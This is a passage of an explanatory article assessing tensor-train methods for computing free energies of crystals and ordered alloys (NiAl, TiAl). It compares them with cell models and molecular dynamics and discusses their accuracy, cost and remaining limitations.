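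An earlier method had also been announced as a solution to the problem. In *Solution to the key problem of statistical physics* (2019), Ning, Gong and colleagues described the exact calculation of the partition function as a problem "standing over one hundred years" and presented an approach that they said was at least 10,000 times faster than the best existing algorithms. Their tests included solid copper and solid argon, two of the three materials used to test THOR, as well as liquid copper, graphene and molecules of 60 carbon atoms. They reported good agreement with molecular dynamics at temperatures up to 2,500 kelvin.

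Gong and colleagues report that, for solid argon, this approach was about ten times as precise as nested sampling, a Monte Carlo method for estimating Z. A method so much faster than sampling probably simplifies how atoms move together, as rank one does. Truong and colleagues cite neither paper in their July manuscript.

### An older relative of rank one

Rank one itself closely resembles the cell model, which geophysicists call "particle-in-a-cell". *Physical Properties of Iron in the Inner Core* describes how it works. The model confines each atom to a cell around its own lattice site and assumes that the atoms move independently. One atom, the "wanderer", moves about its cell while all the others stay on their sites, and the computer calculates the energy at each position. In the notation used here, this amounts to

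Z ≈ exp(−U₀/kT) × [∫ exp(−ΔU(r)/kT) d³r]^N

where r is the wanderer's displacement and ΔU(r) is the energy it costs.

Rank one simplifies further by replacing the integral over the three-dimensional cell with the product of three integrals, along the x, y and z axes. It is therefore a cell model in which even the three coordinates of a single atom are independent. Truong and colleagues do not draw this comparison, which is an inference from the two formulas. Alexandrov and Petsev come close when they label the rank-one result in ordinary coordinates "independent-atom".

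Users of the cell model also used symmetry long before THOR. In 1996, Wasserman and colleagues calculated the wandering atom's energy along only a few special directions, chosen from the symmetry around the lattice site. Truong and colleagues use symmetry in much the same way, letting one fibre represent every atom in copper.

The model's record on iron at the pressures of the Earth's core gives some idea of what to expect from rank one. *Thermodynamics of hexagonal-close-packed iron under Earth's core conditions* says that early results with the model agreed impressively with shock-wave data, even though the model ignores correlations between the atoms' vibrations. The paper then uses a more exact method, which splits the free energy into parts for the rigid lattice, the harmonic vibrations and the anharmonic remainder, and aims to compute each to any required precision.

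In *The particle-in-cell model for ab initio thermodynamics*, Gannarelli, Alfè and Gillan checked the cell model against such calculations. They found it very accurate for some properties but unreliable for anharmonic vibrations. One disagreement was over the shape of the hexagonal iron crystal, which depends on the ratio between its two lattice lengths, c and a. The stable ratio is the one with the lowest free energy. Calculations with the cell model had predicted that this ratio rises strongly with temperature, which led to a new interpretation of why the inner core's stiffness varies with direction. Gannarelli and colleagues' more exact results did not support that prediction.

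*Thermal effects on lattice strain in hcp Fe under pressure* is more favorable to the cell model. In its tests, the model agreed well with a full treatment of the vibrations on both the free energy and the ratio c/a, though it might fail for a crystal close to instability. The paper attributes the earlier controversies to mistakes in applying the model.

Choosing between two values of c/a and locating the transition in tin both require comparing free energies that differ very little. If specialists could disagree about whether treating atoms as independent is accurate enough for one structure of one element, THOR's success with tin is weak evidence of how well it will work on another material.

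### The direct method on alloys

Better evidence came in November 2026 from a preprint by Alexandrov and Petsev, two of the THOR paper's authors. It deals with two ordered alloys, in which the elements alternate in a fixed pattern. In nickel aluminide (NiAl), each atom's eight nearest neighbours are all of the other element. Titanium aluminide (TiAl) consists of alternating layers of titanium and aluminium. The energies come from embedded-atom potentials.

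Alexandrov and Petsev call the 2025 technique "direct TT-cross". At rank one, between 100 and 800 kelvin, it gives the internal energy to within 1 meV (a thousandth of an electronvolt) per atom for NiAl and 3 meV for TiAl. The pressure is less reliable. For NiAl, it is 6 to 7 percent too low in ordinary x, y and z coordinates and 14 to 16 percent too high in normal-mode coordinates. For TiAl, it is 1 to 2 percent too high.

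As in the two-coordinate example, coupling between atoms causes an error in the pressure but not in the energy, and a realistic model of NiAl shows how large the effect is. For small vibrations, Alexandrov and Petsev separate out the coupling between the nickel and aluminium atoms. At 100 kelvin, this coupling accounts for about 14 percent of the pressure and lowers the free energy by 2.88 meV per atom, or 0.33 kT, which is close to the 0.35 kT for the simple chain of springs.

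In ordinary coordinates, a rank-one calculation leaves out both this coupling and the coupling among atoms of the same element. For small vibrations, the free energy it gives for NiAl must therefore be too high by at least 0.33 kT per atom, or 23 meV at 800 kelvin.

Rank one still gives an inaccurate pressure with normal modes, which should do better because they include all the springlike coupling from the start. Exciting one mode slightly changes the stiffness of the others, and rank one leaves this out. The effect is weak for each pair of modes, but a cell of 54 atoms has 159 modes, and the effect adds up over about 12,600 pairs.

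Alexandrov and Petsev also tried higher ranks, on a 54-atom cell of NiAl at 300 kelvin. With normal modes and an adaptive search for pivots, the error in the pressure fell from 11.5 percent at rank one to 2.0 percent at rank six. The computing time rose from 64 to 2,124 core-seconds, whereas molecular dynamics of a cell that size takes them about 6 seconds. By rank six, the matrix S of pivot values was so close to singular that inverting it could magnify small errors several hundred thousand times.

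Other variants did worse. When the program searched for new pivots at each volume, the pressure varied by 4 to 15 percent between runs with different starting points. Pivots fixed in advance gave pressures between −3.9 and 7.6 gigapascals at ranks two to eight, compared with 1.96 from molecular dynamics. The adaptive search failed at every rank in ordinary coordinates, and at rank one it returned about 44 times the right pressure. This failure supports the decision in the 2025 paper to place the pivot at the perfect crystal instead of searching for it.

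None of this contradicts Truong and colleagues, who claimed success in 2025 for crystals of identical particles. Alexandrov and Petsev stand by that claim in their reply, which is a fair defense of the paper. They write that the Boltzmann factor has rank one or two for copper, argon and tin, whereas ordered alloys "do not fit that picture" because the two elements vibrate differently.

It is less clear that the number of elements is what matters. TiAl has two elements, but its pressure at rank one is only 1 to 2 percent off. Exciting one vibration also changes the stiffness of others in a crystal of one element. The good agreement in 2025 does not show that the Boltzmann factor itself has low rank either, because large errors in Z can have almost no effect on the energy and pressure.

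### A different method for alloys

For alloys, Alexandrov and Petsev gave up integrating the Boltzmann factor directly. Their replacement, TT-SCHA, starts from the self-consistent harmonic approximation and uses tensor trains for some of the averages inside it. (They also disclose that they prepared the preprint with the help of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model.)

The computer first finds the best set of coupled springs by the loop of guessing and averaging. Each pass shrinks the remaining error to less than a tenth of its previous size. The computer then adds corrections for behaviour that no springs can reproduce:

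F ≈ F_springs + F₃ + F₄

The term F₃ grows as the square of the temperature and comes from the asymmetry of the forces, since squeezing a bond usually takes more energy than stretching it by the same amount. F₄, the last term Alexandrov and Petsev include, is a sum of three smaller contributions that grow as the cube of the temperature.

All the terms require averages of the energy or its derivatives over the motion of the springs. Most of the energy in these potentials comes from pairs of atoms. The average for a pair involves only the three coordinates of one atom relative to the other, so an ordinary grid of 24 × 24 × 24 points is enough. The rest is the embedding energy, which depends on an atom and all its neighbours. For a cell of 128 atoms, a table of its values would have about 10²⁶⁹ entries, but a tensor train of rank six represents it with about 70,000 numbers.

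The tensor train therefore handles a much smaller part of the calculation than it did in 2025. Most of the answer comes from a 1950s theory and a three-dimensional grid. In a test on NiAl, the part the tensor train handles accounts for about half a percent of the springs' stiffness. The calculation still needs that part, because leaving it out would change the free energy by 0.4 to 0.7 meV per atom, several times the error of the finished method.

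The results are very accurate. Alexandrov and Petsev compared them with molecular dynamics and Frenkel–Ladd free energies for 65,536 atoms, at five temperatures from 600 to 1,000 kelvin. The free energies agree to within 0.13 meV per atom for both alloys, or about 0.002 kT. The pressures agree to within 6 megapascals for TiAl and 20 for NiAl. The disagreement for NiAl mostly grows with temperature, which may be due to the terms missing from the series, but the cause is not established.

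The comparison also exposed a fault in the molecular dynamics simulation. For a cell of 128 atoms at 800 kelvin, it and another kind of simulation gave free energies 15 meV apart, with the tensor-train value in between. Alexandrov and Petsev ran both simulations on a crystal of springs, for which a formula gives the exact answer, and the molecular dynamics result was 16 meV too high. The cause was an option in the thermostat, the part of the program that holds the temperature steady, which subtracted the same random force from light and heavy atoms.

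With that option turned off and the other simulation also changed, the two simulations agreed within their noise. Their combined value was 3.3 meV below the tensor-train result for the whole cell, or 0.026 meV per atom. This lends some support to Petsev's 2025 remark that tensor networks could serve as a benchmark for other approaches, although the source of the error was found using the formula for springs.

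### The cost at equal accuracy

Alexandrov and Petsev report large savings in some comparisons and none in others. The table sets their figures beside the one for tin.

| Calculation | Tensor-train method (core hours) | Simulation (core hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin phase diagram, 2025 | about 5 | 2,560 | 512 |
| NiAl at five temperatures, against 65,536 atoms, one run | 0.31 | 129 | 420 |
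| The same, three runs | 0.92 | 129 | 140 |
| TiAl at five temperatures, against 65,536 atoms, one run | 0.23 | 114 | 500 |
| The same, three runs | 0.69 | 114 | 165 |
| NiAl free energy at 800 K, 128 atoms | about 0.3 | about 0.5 | about 2 |
| NiAl pressure at 800 K, against 1,024 atoms | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The accuracy figures for the two alloys are averages over three runs, because the result depends slightly on TT-cross's starting pivots. The ratios of 140 and 165 therefore match the published accuracy better than those of 420 and 500.

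The size of the simulated crystal explains most of the remaining difference. Molecular dynamics needs more computation as the number of atoms grows. TT-SCHA works with one atom of each element and its neighbours, so it gives the result for an infinite crystal with a fixed amount of computation. This helps anyone who needs the properties of bulk material without errors from a small cell.

But a simulation of 65,536 atoms also takes a lot of computing. Its free energy had a statistical error of 0.004 meV per atom, about thirty times smaller than the difference between the two methods. For the 128-atom cell, Alexandrov and Petsev compared the computing each method needed when the simulation's error was 3 meV for the whole cell. The tensor-train calculation needed about half as much as the simulation, but they write that this is "not a speed advantage of the tensor-train method". For the pressure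 alone, one run of molecular dynamics needed less computing than the tensor-train calculation at every temperature they tested, for both alloys.

The ratio of 512 for tin might shrink in the same way if both methods had to reach the same accuracy. Readers cannot tell from the 2025 manuscript, because it gives neither the number of tin atoms in the simulations nor the statistical error of the simulated line.

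### Materials and conditions still out of reach

TT-SCHA describes vibrations around a single crystal structure, well below the melting point. Alexandrov and Petsev exclude melting, phase transitions and defects that strongly displace nearby atoms. Excluding phase transitions is a step back from 2025, when the most valuable result was the tin phase diagram. One could in principle compute the free energies of two structures separately and compare them, as Truong and colleagues did for tin, but Alexandrov and Petsev do not claim this.

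The alloys are also a special case, because the reduction to one representative atom of each element doesn't work for many common alloys. In those alloys, including ordinary brass, atoms of different elements share the same lattice sites more or less at random, so no two neighbourhoods are quite alike.

The argument for low rank also depends on the choice of potential. It relies on an embedded-atom formula splitting into pairs and a small remainder, and Alexandrov and Petsev say that it does not cover other forms. They have not shown that TT-SCHA works with neural-network potentials such as HIP-NN, although the laboratories had presented compatibility with learned models as one of THOR's strengths.

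The series of corrections has no proven range of validity either. Alexandrov and Petsev instead check that F₄ stays small compared with F₃. Its contribution to the free energy rises from about 6 percent of F₃'s at 600 kelvin to about 13 percent at 1,000 kelvin. They make no claim about conditions in which F₄ is no longer small.

Neither version covers liquids or glasses, the latter of which have an enormous number of slightly different arrangements around which to expand. For these materials, the old difficulty is much closer to what the headlines described.

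The THOR code is public, so other groups could test the 2025 method. No independent test is known, and the only known follow-up is by Alexandrov and Petsev themselves. The most informative test would compare rank-one and rank-two free energies for copper and argon with Frenkel–Ladd values, because Truong and colleagues did not check free energies for either material.
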